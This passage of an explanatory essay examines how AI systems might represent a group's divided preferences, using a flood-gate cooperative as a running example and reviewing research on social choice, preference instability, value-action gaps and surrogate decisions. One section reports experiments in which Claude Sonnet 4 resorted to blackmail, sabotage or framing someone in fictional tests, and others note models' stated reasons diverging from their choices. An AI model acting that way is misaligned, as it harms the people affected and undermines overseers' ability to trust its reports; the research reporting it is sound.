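GPT-4 judged the trained language models too, so no people took part in this test. For the smaller group, it rated the new method's answers above the original model's 60 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when training used a single reward model and ten-to-one data. The larger group's result was also slightly better, at 57.5 per cent compared with 55.

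Both groups could gain because their wishes were compatible. In another experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. The cooperative's gate can't be open and shut at once. The method would choose Shut, although 90 households prefer Half.

The outcome also depends on how many groups the developers look for, and Chakraborty and colleagues looked for two. If the method grouped the fishing families with the town homes, the combined group's average ratings would be 1.75 for Open, 6.75 for Half and 5.25 for Shut. Half would then have the highest rating from its least satisfied group, so a method meant to protect the worst-off would choose the position that the fishing families rate at 0.

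Comparing groups also requires a common starting point for their scores, which members' choices between options don't provide. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit that group's choices equally well but could change which group appears worst off.

### A slate of statements with a place for minorities

A group that wants to describe its opinions, and doesn't yet have to act on them, can give several answers. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to condense many people's opinions into a short slate of statements, with a guarantee for minorities. If there are n members and k statements, each statement represents n/k members. If at least n/k members would all rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, then at least one of them is guaranteed to be represented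 by a statement that he or she rates at or above that level.

To build the slate, the model writes a statement that n/k members would all rate as highly as possible. The algorithm adds it to the slate, sets aside the n/k members who like it most, and repeats the process with the remaining members. The majority can't fill the whole slate, because each member counts towards only one statement.

With five statements, a view would need support from 20 households to be guaranteed representation, so the ten fishing families could be left out. Ten statements would guarantee them representation, but that guarantee requires only one of the ten families to be satisfied.

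In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion policy and used GPT-4o in an elaborate procedure to produce five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible. Eighty-four people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for a representative slate of statements, 78 people said the same, only six fewer than with the more elaborate method.

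The largest bloc that the slate failed to represent was five people who fully agreed with a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases. The guarantee doesn't cover a bloc that small, so the slate can leave out their view without violating it.

The guarantee also assumes that the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. In Fish and colleagues' tests, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves a version of the guarantee that allows for errors and weakens gradually as they grow. This version limits the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold a view and one person disagrees, a slate with one statement for each side would make opinion look evenly divided. The sequel's rule gives the majority nine tenths of the space.

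### Choosing a jury of predicted members

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator of a system choose whose views count. The paper deals with software that decides whether online comments are toxic, a question on which the people who label the training data often disagree. A model learns to predict how each of these annotators would rate a new comment. The operator specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, evenly split between White, Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander jurors. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, and uses the result of the median jury. The model treats annotators as individuals so that members of the same group can still disagree.

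Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, and researchers could analyse 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as an ordinary model's training data would imply. They changed about 14 per cent of decisions, mostly on more divisive comments. Two annotators disagreed 46 per cent of the time about comments whose decisions changed, and 37 per cent about the rest.

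Suppose the cooperative used a jury of twelve with four seats for each group. Its average ratings would be 4.3 for Open, 5.7 for Half and 5.3 for Shut. If one of the town's seats went to a fishing family, Half would fall to 4.9 and Shut would win with 5.4. The person who allocates the seats can therefore decide the gate's position. Gordon and colleagues' software finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, so members could at least see when the result depends on a single seat. The jury also needs a voting rule. If the twelve jurors compared the positions in pairs, eight would prefer Open to Half, eight Half to Shut, and eight Shut to Open, so no position would beat both of the others.

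### Winning some of the time

A minority that loses every vote may do better if the group treats its decisions as a series. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* considers rules under which a minority with a tenth of the members gets its way about a tenth of the time.

One such rule, which goes back to the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén, gives every decision a load of 1, which the supporters of the winning option share equally. The rule chooses the option whose supporters would have the lowest total load per household after winning. Suppose 90 households oppose the ten fishing families on ten decisions in a row. Each majority win adds 1/90 to the load of each of the 90 households, while a win for the families would add 1/10 to each of theirs, which is nine times as much. The majority therefore wins the first eight decisions, and the families win either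 the ninth or the tenth, whereas they would win none under majority voting.

The rule counts every decision equally, however much is at stake, so the families could win a vote on the colour of the boathouse and lose one on their oyster beds. They could also go out of business while waiting for their turn.

### Reporting the spread of views

Some researchers would rather have models show disagreement than settle it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three kinds of model that could do this. The first presents the whole range of reasonable answers, the second answers from whichever perspective the user asks for, and the third gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Feng and colleagues, pursues all three by having a large language model consult smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular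 community. If the system represents a community badly, developers can add a small model for it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied a similar idea to reward models in what they call distributional preference learning. In one version, each option gets an average score μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b is

Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Pooled comparisons may not contain enough information to recover people's true ratings, but ideal estimates for the cooperative would be 6.7 with a standard deviation of 4.1 for Open, 7.5 with 2.5 for Half, and 5.1 with 0.3 for Shut. The engineer could see at a glance that Shut is the only position the households rate about equally.

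Using the spread of an answer's estimated scores can also make a model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of two datasets, one in which people had chosen the more helpful answer and one in which they had chosen the less harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Judging each answer by the lowest 1 per cent of its estimated scores reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy in recognising helpful answers fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

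If the engineer used this method for the gate, she would have to choose the cut-off carefully. The fishing families are 10 per cent of the cooperative, so Shut wins if she judges each position by the rating that marks off the least satisfied 5 per cent of households. If she uses 20 per cent instead, the rating for Half is 8 and Half wins, as it would if the families had no opinion.

### When the group can act only once

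The gate can hold only one position at a time, so the engineer cannot give each group its own answer. She can learn what is at stake from a slate of statements or a report on the spread of views, but neither is enough to determine what she should do. Taking turns produces a decision, but the silt stays where it lands, and a win next year may not help a family that has lost its living tonight. The engineer can still use majority voting, the highest average, protection for the worst-off group, or a jury whose seats the members allocated beforehand. Each gives her a single position but leaves some households much worse off than another rule would.

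Compensation can reduce that loss. The ratings of Half total 750 points, and those of Shut total 510. Suppose, for simplicity, that payments can move points between households. If each farm and town home gave up two thirds of a point, every fishing family could receive 6 points. The farms would then rate Half at 7.3, the town homes at 8.3 and the fishing families at 6. No household would be worse off than with the gate shut, and Half would be the best choice both on average and for the worst-off group.

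The farms would still prefer Open, so the cooperative would have to agree on the payments before the flood, while the farms have a reason to bargain. Some losses can't be compensated. For those, the most defensible rule is probably to exclude any position that would ruin a group and then choose the highest average among the rest. If ruin means a rating below 3, the rule gives Shut without compensation and Half with it.

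### Members too few or too silent to count

Suppose a family living on a houseboat just below the gate rates Half at 0, and the other 99 households all rate it at 8. The standard deviation would be 0.8, the same as if 50 households rated it at 7.2 and the other 50 at 8.8. A reader given only the standard deviation couldn't distinguish one family's ruin from a mild difference of opinion.

Most of the other remedies also work only for minorities above a certain size. The guarantee for slates covers only groups of at least n/k members. The jury software doesn't allow juries to include a group with too few annotators, and Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4 per cent of the jurors that moderators requested because the data had too few people with the right combination of traits. In Brodkey and colleagues' method, accuracy for a group depends on how many of its members have answered. If a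 group makes up 1 per cent of a random sample, reaching a given accuracy for that group takes a sample a hundred times as large as reaching it for the whole population. The cooperative could interview the houseboat family for longer, but only if it already knew that the family's situation was unusual.

Other people never answer. Seasonal workers, for example, may sleep in huts beside the channel without being members of the cooperative, and a voting rule can't count views they haven't given. A model could guess their views from those of similar people, but models tend to give everyone in a group the same typical opinion. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that finding marginalised people and giving them real influence takes institutional and participatory work, which formal methods can help evaluate but can't replace. They suggest that advocacy organisations or regulators could represent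 people who lack the expertise to take part. They also think a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, should decide how much weight each group receives.

The cooperative can also protect people it hasn't heard from by limiting what any vote, real or predicted, can authorize. For example, it could forbid the engineer from opening the gate while anyone is asleep beside the channel. This would protect the workers whatever the hundred households prefer, but only if someone remembers the huts when writing the rule.

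## Do stated values settle a case nobody discussed?

Suppose the members had forgotten to write a rule about the huts beside the channel and written only "protect the vulnerable". If the gate stays shut, the river floods the town's low streets, where most of the pensioners live. If it opens fully, the surge could sweep away the seasonal workers' huts, and the silt could ruin fishing families who have no savings. The households could all sincerely support the principle and still disagree about the gate.

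Sometimes the members' values don't favor any one decision, so even a perfect model couldn't derive one from them. In other cases the values are clear enough, and the model repeats them but doesn't act on them. Better training may fix the second problem but not the first, because the members never settled which value takes priority.

### One value, two decisions

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. In one comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain ten years of life from the transplant, while patient B had no dependents and would gain twenty. One participant chose B for the extra years. Another also considered years of life but chose A, because ten years could be the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult". Overall, twelve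 participants chose A and eight chose B.

People also cared about the same fact for different reasons. Some gave weight to time on the waiting list because a long wait suggested urgent need, and others because they thought it fair to serve people in order. These reasons support the same decision until a patient joins the list late with only a year to live. A model that has learned only that waiting time matters has no basis for deciding that case.

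Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds during the interview about whether a fact was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work after surgery shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information might change them. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that explaining a choice can change it. The cooperative's members ticked boxes on a questionnaire and never had to explain their answers.

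### Asking the same people again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers. Participants chose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They departed from their usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the three that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

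People spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. They wavered most when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible comparisons, only a little more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting method, which reached only 89 per cent agreement when tested on a perfectly consistent rule.

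Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. This matters for a group model because models trained on the least stable people's choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher than those trained on the most stable people's choices. For the least stable people, the models also tended to become less accurate as participants answered more questions after training. These changes occurred within about two weeks, whereas the cooperative's questionnaire is a year old.

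In both studies, people with nothing at stake chose between fictional patients. A fishing family may give much steadier answers about its own oyster beds. But households that would lose something at every gate position are the most likely to waver, and their votes could decide a close count.

### Preferences that form while people decide

Psychologists explain these changes not only by inattention but also by preference construction, the theory that people often have no settled preference beforehand and work one out as they choose. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that choosing can itself change what people prefer, most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain. Few farmers have had to choose between their own field and a neighbour's oyster bed. If the theory is right, a farmer may have no preference about tonight's gate until she faces the decision, in which case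 last year's questionnaire can't have recorded one.

The choices that Keswani and colleagues collected fit this theory but don't prove it. About half of their participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers, or they may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide. The researchers conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and that developers need to collect people's reasons too.

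Supporters of virtual democracy can reply that a group may be steadier than its members, because random changes largely cancel out in a count. Suppose each household independently switches from its usual answer 14 per cent of the time. If 58 households usually favour halfway and 42 usually favour fully open, halfway wins a majority more than nine times in ten. If the usual split is 53 to 47, it wins only about two times in three. Boerstler and colleagues had a real case this close, in which one patient won 53 per cent of all choices. They thought the participants' instability made it hard to be sure that the group preferred that patient.

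Averaging also evens out less of the variation in a small group. With the same 14 per cent, the share of households that favours a position typically differs from its average by 3 or 4 percentage points across all hundred households, but by about 11 among the ten fishing families.

The reply also depends on households' views changing independently. If the rising river frightens most of the farmers, or makes most of them more generous, their views will shift in the same direction. Last year's average would then be wrong, however steady it had looked.

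### What models say they value and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. It compares the principles a model gives when asked a general question with its choices in concrete cases.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), models first said whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as equality or social power, in settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. In a separate task, they chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. For health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power but then picked the action that expressed it. Shen and colleagues scored the match between statements and choices with F1, which is 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4o-mini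 did best, with 0.56. Its choice contradicted its statement in only about 15 per cent of cases, but F1 probably makes the match look worse because it depends heavily on the rarer answer. For several models, the match was weaker in African and Asian settings than in North American and European ones.

People usually ask a chatbot for advice rather than for a choice between two actions. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) therefore wrote 4,941 requests for advice for *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* and had GPT-4o select which of ten broad values a good reply should encourage. GPT-4o then wrote the reply, and other models labeled the values it expressed. The score for how well the selected and expressed values matched was 0.45 when GPT-4o answered at once and 0.42 when it first reasoned in four steps. Random labels would score about 0.30. On a sample of 500 requests, reasoning also lowered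 the match for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but slightly raised it for Gemini 3 Flash. Values such as achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice.

These scores may exaggerate the problem. A reply that leaves out a value counts as neutral towards it, even though good advice to a worried student need not mention everything the adviser cares about. The models tested are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent survey, still describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what models predict and how they behave as agents.

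A model's stated reasons for its choices are also an imperfect guide. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A simple formula fitted to each model's choices predicted 80 per cent of new ones, so the choices followed a regular pattern. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the one with the most weight in the formula only 61 per cent of the time. The formula is itself an estimate, and the match was better for GPT-5-mini with reasoning switched on, at 72 to 85 per cent. Still, if the cooperative's model reports that it opened the gate halfway "to share the loss", the engineer can't be sure that this was the reason.

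Agents that use websites have a related weakness. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that the values and preferences in their instructions steer their decisions, but that the agents remain highly sensitive to whatever stands out on the page. A flashing alert about the town could therefore outweigh a plain table about the oyster beds, whatever values the members had written down.

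A model can also follow a value too rigidly. In a small case study in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-4o played an office worker who strongly valued independence and only moderately valued pleasure. After an exhausting day, the character almost always went to the gym, although many independent people would have rested. A gate model with this fault might follow the rule "no group should bear the whole loss" even on a night when splitting the loss would ruin two groups and leaving it all to one would only inconvenience that group.

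### Whether training on reasons carries over

Anthropic's researchers have tested whether a model behaves better in unfamiliar situations if its training includes the reasons for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22 per cent of trials. Further training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

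They got the same improvement from examples that were quite unlike the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so the model itself was never tempted. The examples contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptation examples. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without it, the rate was 19 per cent.

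Kutasov and colleagues also worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, so they had learned to do more than recite it. But the models answered differently when the researchers asked "what do you think" than when they asked what Claude believed.

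This is good evidence that a model can extend a clear principle to a new situation. But nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so these tests had a right answer. Decent people disagree about what the principle requires in the flood gate case. Even a perfect understanding of why the cooperative wants to protect the vulnerable might not settle the choice between the pensioners and the fishing families.

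The principles also belonged to Anthropic, and the cooperative would want a model that can follow the cooperative's own. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to draft an answer, criticise it against whatever principles the prompt contains, and revise it. They drew a different set of principles at random for each training prompt, so that no model could succeed by memorising one list. They compared each trained model with its untrained version, giving both the same principles, none of which had appeared in training. A language-model judge rated the trained model's answers as fitting the principles better in 82 to 95 per cent of comparisons. In medicine, which the training did not cover, the figure was 63 to 91 per cent, and in finance it was 51 to 82 per cent. Human raters checked one of the models and also preferred its answers.

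A win in these comparisons means only that one answer fits the principles better than another, and both may fit badly. Bell and colleagues tested written answers and left the behaviour of agents to later work. Many of their principles were also easy to satisfy together, such as being friendly and presenting information accessibly. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) argues that fine-tuning improves scores on moral tasks by teaching models how words go together, which falls short of understanding what a moral judgement implies in context. The large carry-over in Anthropic's later experiments is evidence against a strong version of that claim, at least for clear-cut cases.

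Members could help by writing down their reasons. "Spare the oyster beds" doesn't cover a flood that threatens the hospital road. Adding "because a family can't earn a living while they recover" at least shows what the members would be weighing against keeping the road open for ambulances. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a constitution built partly from people's reasons, which survey participants strongly preferred to one without them. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard tests, but the model trained on the one with reasons put more emphasis on ethics and safety.

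### Present, considered or idealised preferences

If people's preferences change, someone has to choose which ones the model should follow. Present preferences reflect the members' factual mistakes, and considered judgements take time to form. A third option is what the members would want under ideal conditions they will never reach.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a simple case. A man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If the aim is to give him what he wants, he should get box B. Yudkowsky then goes well beyond correcting factual mistakes. He imagines people who know more, think faster, are more like the people they wished they were, and have "grown up farther together". The AI would act where humanity's resulting wishes agree, and it would need less agreement to refrain from something than to do it. He had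 in mind a future AI far more capable than people, and he did not have a method for calculating what those wishes would be.

He recognised several ways the extrapolation could go wrong. It might be impossible to predict where someone's reflection would end, which he called spread. The result might contradict itself, which he called muddle. It might also be so far from the person's present views that nobody could explain it to them, which he called distance.

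An idealisation that is far from people's present views is very hard to check. Suppose a model predicts that the fishing families would accept the loss of their beds if they knew more and thought more clearly. The families' protests can't refute this, because they don't yet know more or think more clearly. The same reasoning would shield a badly mistaken model from criticism, and a contractor who simply wanted the gate open could use it too. Yudkowsky discussed a safeguard called the Last Judge, someone who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it. The judge could stop an obvious disaster but couldn't tell whether a merely surprising outcome was wise or mistaken.

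Smaller idealisations can be checked. The cooperative could tell thirty randomly chosen households how long oyster beds take to recover, ask them about the gate again, and compare their answers with the model's prediction of what informed members would say. If the answers match, the cooperative has some justification for letting the model correct that mistake for everyone. No similar experiment can show what the households would want if they were better people.

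### How conversation with a model changes opinions

Deliberative polls apply a modest form of idealisation by surveying a representative sample of the public before and after its members study and discuss the issues. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the changes of opinion in four such American polls with the changes that come from talking to a language model.

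The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from the polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. About three quarters of the participants discussed one group of proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44 per cent of the participants who had one said it had changed their views.

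Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the conversations. This link was statistically significant for the political proposals and for those about chatbots, but the travel conversations showed no such link. The six models differed little. Hewitt and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' influence is broadly healthy. The result is encouraging, but a statistically significant link can still be weak, and people can reach the same opinion for worse reasons.

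The conversations also left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican about the same as before, whereas the polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. A farmer and an oyster grower who each spent ten minutes with a chatbot might both learn something about silt without coming any closer to agreement.

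In this experiment, real people thought about the proposals and changed their minds, so it supports using a model to help members reach a considered judgement before a flood. It doesn't show that a model can predict that judgement for people who are asleep. In the Shin-Kori test, the simulated citizens ended on the opposite side from the real panel.

### Finding out whether the values or the model failed

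The cooperative could test its written principles on cases its members did not discuss when drafting them, such as a flood that threatens the hospital road, a chemical spill upstream or a gate that jams half open. Two randomly chosen panels of thirty households would study each case and decide it separately, and some members would answer again two weeks later. The model would get the principles and the reasons behind them. It would have to operate a simulated gate, because describing what it would do is easier.

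If the panels and the model all reach the same decision, the members' values probably settle that case. If the panels agree with each other but the model differs, either the model is wrong or the members left something important out of the text. If the panels disagree with each other, the values don't settle the case, and more training won't help because there is no right answer for the model to learn. The model should then report that the members are divided.

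The developers would also need to check that the model was using the principles at all. They could reverse the priority of homes and livelihoods in the text and see whether the model's decision about the gate changes. They could also change the colour of the flood alert, which should make no difference.

Suppose the panels agree on 15 of 20 cases, each with three possible gate positions. Random guessing would match about five of the 15. A model that matched 14 would greatly strengthen the argument for written values, unless a simple rule such as always opening the gate halfway did nearly as well.

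## When is acting fast worth the risk of misreading the group?

Two panels of thirty households would need several weeks to work through twenty test cases, but the cooperative has only twenty minutes to decide during a flood. That difference is a large part of the case for a group model. Leike says citizens take weeks or months to deliberate, while a simulation could finish in hours or minutes. But he wanted that speed for provisional answers, and he warned against relying too heavily on simulated democracy when a decision really matters.

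When a decision can't wait for an assembly, a group without a model usually lets someone on duty act, follows an earlier rule, or leaves things as they are. A fast model should be compared with these alternatives, not just with a slow assembly, because it is worth having only if it does better than they do.

### Many small decisions, one emergency, or a secret

A company that runs a chatbot faces millions of small questions about what it should say. Few are urgent, but there are far too many for people to discuss. Each mistake does little harm and the company can correct it later, so predicted votes or written principles are probably good enough for most of these questions. Leike also wants real people to keep checking some of the results. If a panel reviewed 200 randomly chosen answers and rejected 20, the error rate for all the answers would probably lie between 6 and 14 per cent. The panel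 should also look at who the mistakes affect, because small slights repeated many times against the same people add up to a larger harm.

The flood gate is a single emergency, so there is no sample of decisions to check, and a good decision next year won't make up for oysters lost this year. The members can best decide beforehand, by agreeing on principles or a flood plan, as the third and fourth views recommend. A predicted vote could then serve as advice on a night the plan doesn't cover. AI representatives would probably add little to that prediction, since Jang and colleagues' agents reached much the same totals with or without a discussion.

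Sometimes a group has plenty of time but can't share the facts with every member. Suppose the police tell the board that someone plans to sabotage the gate, and ask it to keep quiet. Leike's simulated citizens could consider the secret, so the second view is most useful here. But he would publish the full discussion only for questions that involve no private information, so members couldn't check what the agents said for them. A dozen randomly chosen members could also promise secrecy and meet in person, since there is no hurry. They might use the simulation to find objections that absent members would raise.

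### What the cooperative could do without a model

On the night of the flood, the obvious alternative to the model is the engineer on duty. She can see the river, and she may know that the fishing families moved half their stock last week, which last year's questionnaire couldn't record. She may also live on one of the low streets, which could sway her decision. Nobody has measured how well someone in her position guesses what members want, so it is hard to say whether a model that is right 70 per cent of the time would do better.

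The cooperative could also keep a panel on call. Twelve households would keep their phones on for a week, and vote on the gate if at least seven answered within ten minutes. These would be real votes by people who know tonight's facts. A random draw would have about a one in four chance of including no fishing family, so the cooperative should reserve some seats for fishing families. On a much larger scale, the political theorist Hélène Landemore suggests that AI could support so many rolling mini-publics that a large share of the population would take part, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

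If a decision can wait until evening, a model that answers in seconds has little advantage, because the group can deliberate and vote that day. A speech on the Taiwanese transcript site SayIt describes a mini-public that met online in 45 rooms. After about an hour, language models began combining the rooms' ideas. Experts answered questions about whether the proposals were feasible, and the participants voted at the end of the day. More than 85 per cent thought the proposals were very good. Recruiting participants presumably took longer, but a group can recruit a panel before a question arises.

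A group can also start with a safe default and vote later. This works when one option keeps the others open, as when a food charity stores tinned soup until it has chosen a recipient. The gate has no such option, because leaving it shut floods the town. The engineer can still sound the siren and start the pumps at once without using a model of the members' values.

### Deliberating before the crisis

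In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry argues that people do not have to choose between thinking and acting fast. According to Hadfield's (2011) review of the book, Scarry holds that people think in an emergency through habits, which they can choose and practise beforehand. She often equates these habits with laws, protocols and procedures. On this account, a group with a flood plan has already deliberated about what to do in a flood.

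Honig (2014), in *Three Models of Emergency Politics*, describes two of Scarry's examples. Where a society trains everyone in CPR, strangers help a person whose heart has stopped without waiting for an expert, and fewer people die. Communities in Saskatchewan sign mutual-aid contracts for floods, fires and droughts, and hold exercises every year. The contracts specify who brings which tool, because otherwise everyone might bring a shovel when a rope is also needed.

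Scarry also argues that an emergency plan needs the consent of the people who will have to cooperate with it. American plans give certain officials special evacuation passes, but those officials can't get through a traffic jam unless other drivers move aside, and nobody has told those drivers about the plan. The cooperative has the same problem if its model floods the lowest fields at night and the farmers didn't know to move their cattle first.

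Scarry writes in *To paraphrase Dr Johnson* that governments often falsely claim there is no time for ordinary deliberation. A board with a fast model would be similarly tempted to call an awkward irrigation dispute an emergency. The members could prevent this by defining an emergency in advance, for example as the river rising above a certain mark.

But preparation has limits. Honig contrasts Scarry's cases with the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, which was unexpected and unprecedented. The American government met it with indifference, no one had a plan to follow, and activists had to force the authorities to respond. Plans can also fail to reflect what people want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records agreed with their stated preferences only 30.2 per cent of the time. An annual flood exercise would let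 members correct the plan as well as practise it. A language model could invent flood scenarios the plan doesn't cover, for members to debate in the spring.

### When acting now is better than waiting

A simple calculation shows how accuracy, delay and harm trade off. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the right act is worth 1 and a wrong one costs h. Waiting costs d but always leads to the right answer, so it is worth 1 − d. If the model is right with probability p, acting on its answer now is worth p − (1 − p)h on average. Acting now is better than waiting when

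d > (1 − p)(1 + h)

The table gives the cost of delay above which acting now pays.

| Chance that the model is right | Mild mistake (h = 0.5) | Serious mistake (h = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.075 | 0.25 |

If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are easy to undo (h = 0.5), acting is better than waiting when delay would lose more than 30 per cent of the benefit. If its mistakes are serious (h = 4), acting is better only when delay would lose more than the entire benefit. Reducing h from 4 to 0.5 by making the act easier to reverse lowers the threshold as much as raising the model's accuracy from 80 to 94 per cent would. The cooperative might therefore gain more from a movable silt barrier around the oyster beds than from a better model.

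Deliberation also goes wrong sometimes. If waiting gives the right answer with probability q, the threshold becomes (q − p)(1 + h). With p at 0.8 and h at 4, the threshold is 1.0 if deliberation is always right, but 0.5 if it is right 90% of the time. Comparing a model with an ideal assembly therefore sets too high a standard for the model.

In the flood, waiting for a meeting leaves the gate shut while the water comes in, so d is probably well above 1 and somebody should act. But the engineer can act as quickly as the model. If their mistakes are equally harmful, whichever is right more often is the better choice. With h at 4, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time does 0.25 better than an engineer who is right 75 per cent of the time, and 0.25 worse than one who is right 85 per cent of the time.

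Their mistakes may not be equally harmful, though. Suppose the engineer is right 75 per cent of the time and is too cautious when she is wrong, so each mistake subtracts only 1. Her decisions are then worth 0.5 on average. The model would do better on a test that counted only correct answers, but its decisions are worth nothing on average because its serious mistakes cancel out the benefit of its correct decisions.

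The most doubtful number is p, because a model's average accuracy on survey questions may be very different from its accuracy on a flood the survey never mentioned. The calculation also assumes that the members have agreed on which rule makes a decision right.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Doctors have long faced a similar problem when a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions. They usually ask a relative, known as a surrogate, to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well this works, researchers ask patients what they would want in imagined illnesses and have their surrogates guess the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs in total, and found that surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed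 treatment with them beforehand.

*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports from the same review that surrogates were 79 per cent accurate about patients' current health and 58 per cent accurate about dementia. The type of conversation may matter too. In one small study that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* summarises, surrogates guessed better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

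In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler asked whether a crude rule could predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates could. The rule assumes that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, but not otherwise. In the scenarios they could compare, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, which would use large surveys to estimate what people with similar characteristics want.

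Stroke treatment is closer to the flood because doctors have very little time. A separate study of 200 patient–surrogate pairs, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked about imagined strokes. Surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug 96 per cent of the time, but assuming that everyone wanted it would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. For a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right 87 per cent of the time, and assuming that everyone would prefer the drug would have been right in 90.5 per cent of cases. When most people want the same thing, a default can be more accurate than someone who knows the patient well. The cooperative, too, needs a predictor mainly for questions that divide its members.

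*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first predictor to use machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want CPR. Three versions used demographic details, information likely to appear in medical records, and fuller information about personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three versions predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did.

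### Language models that predict a patient's wishes

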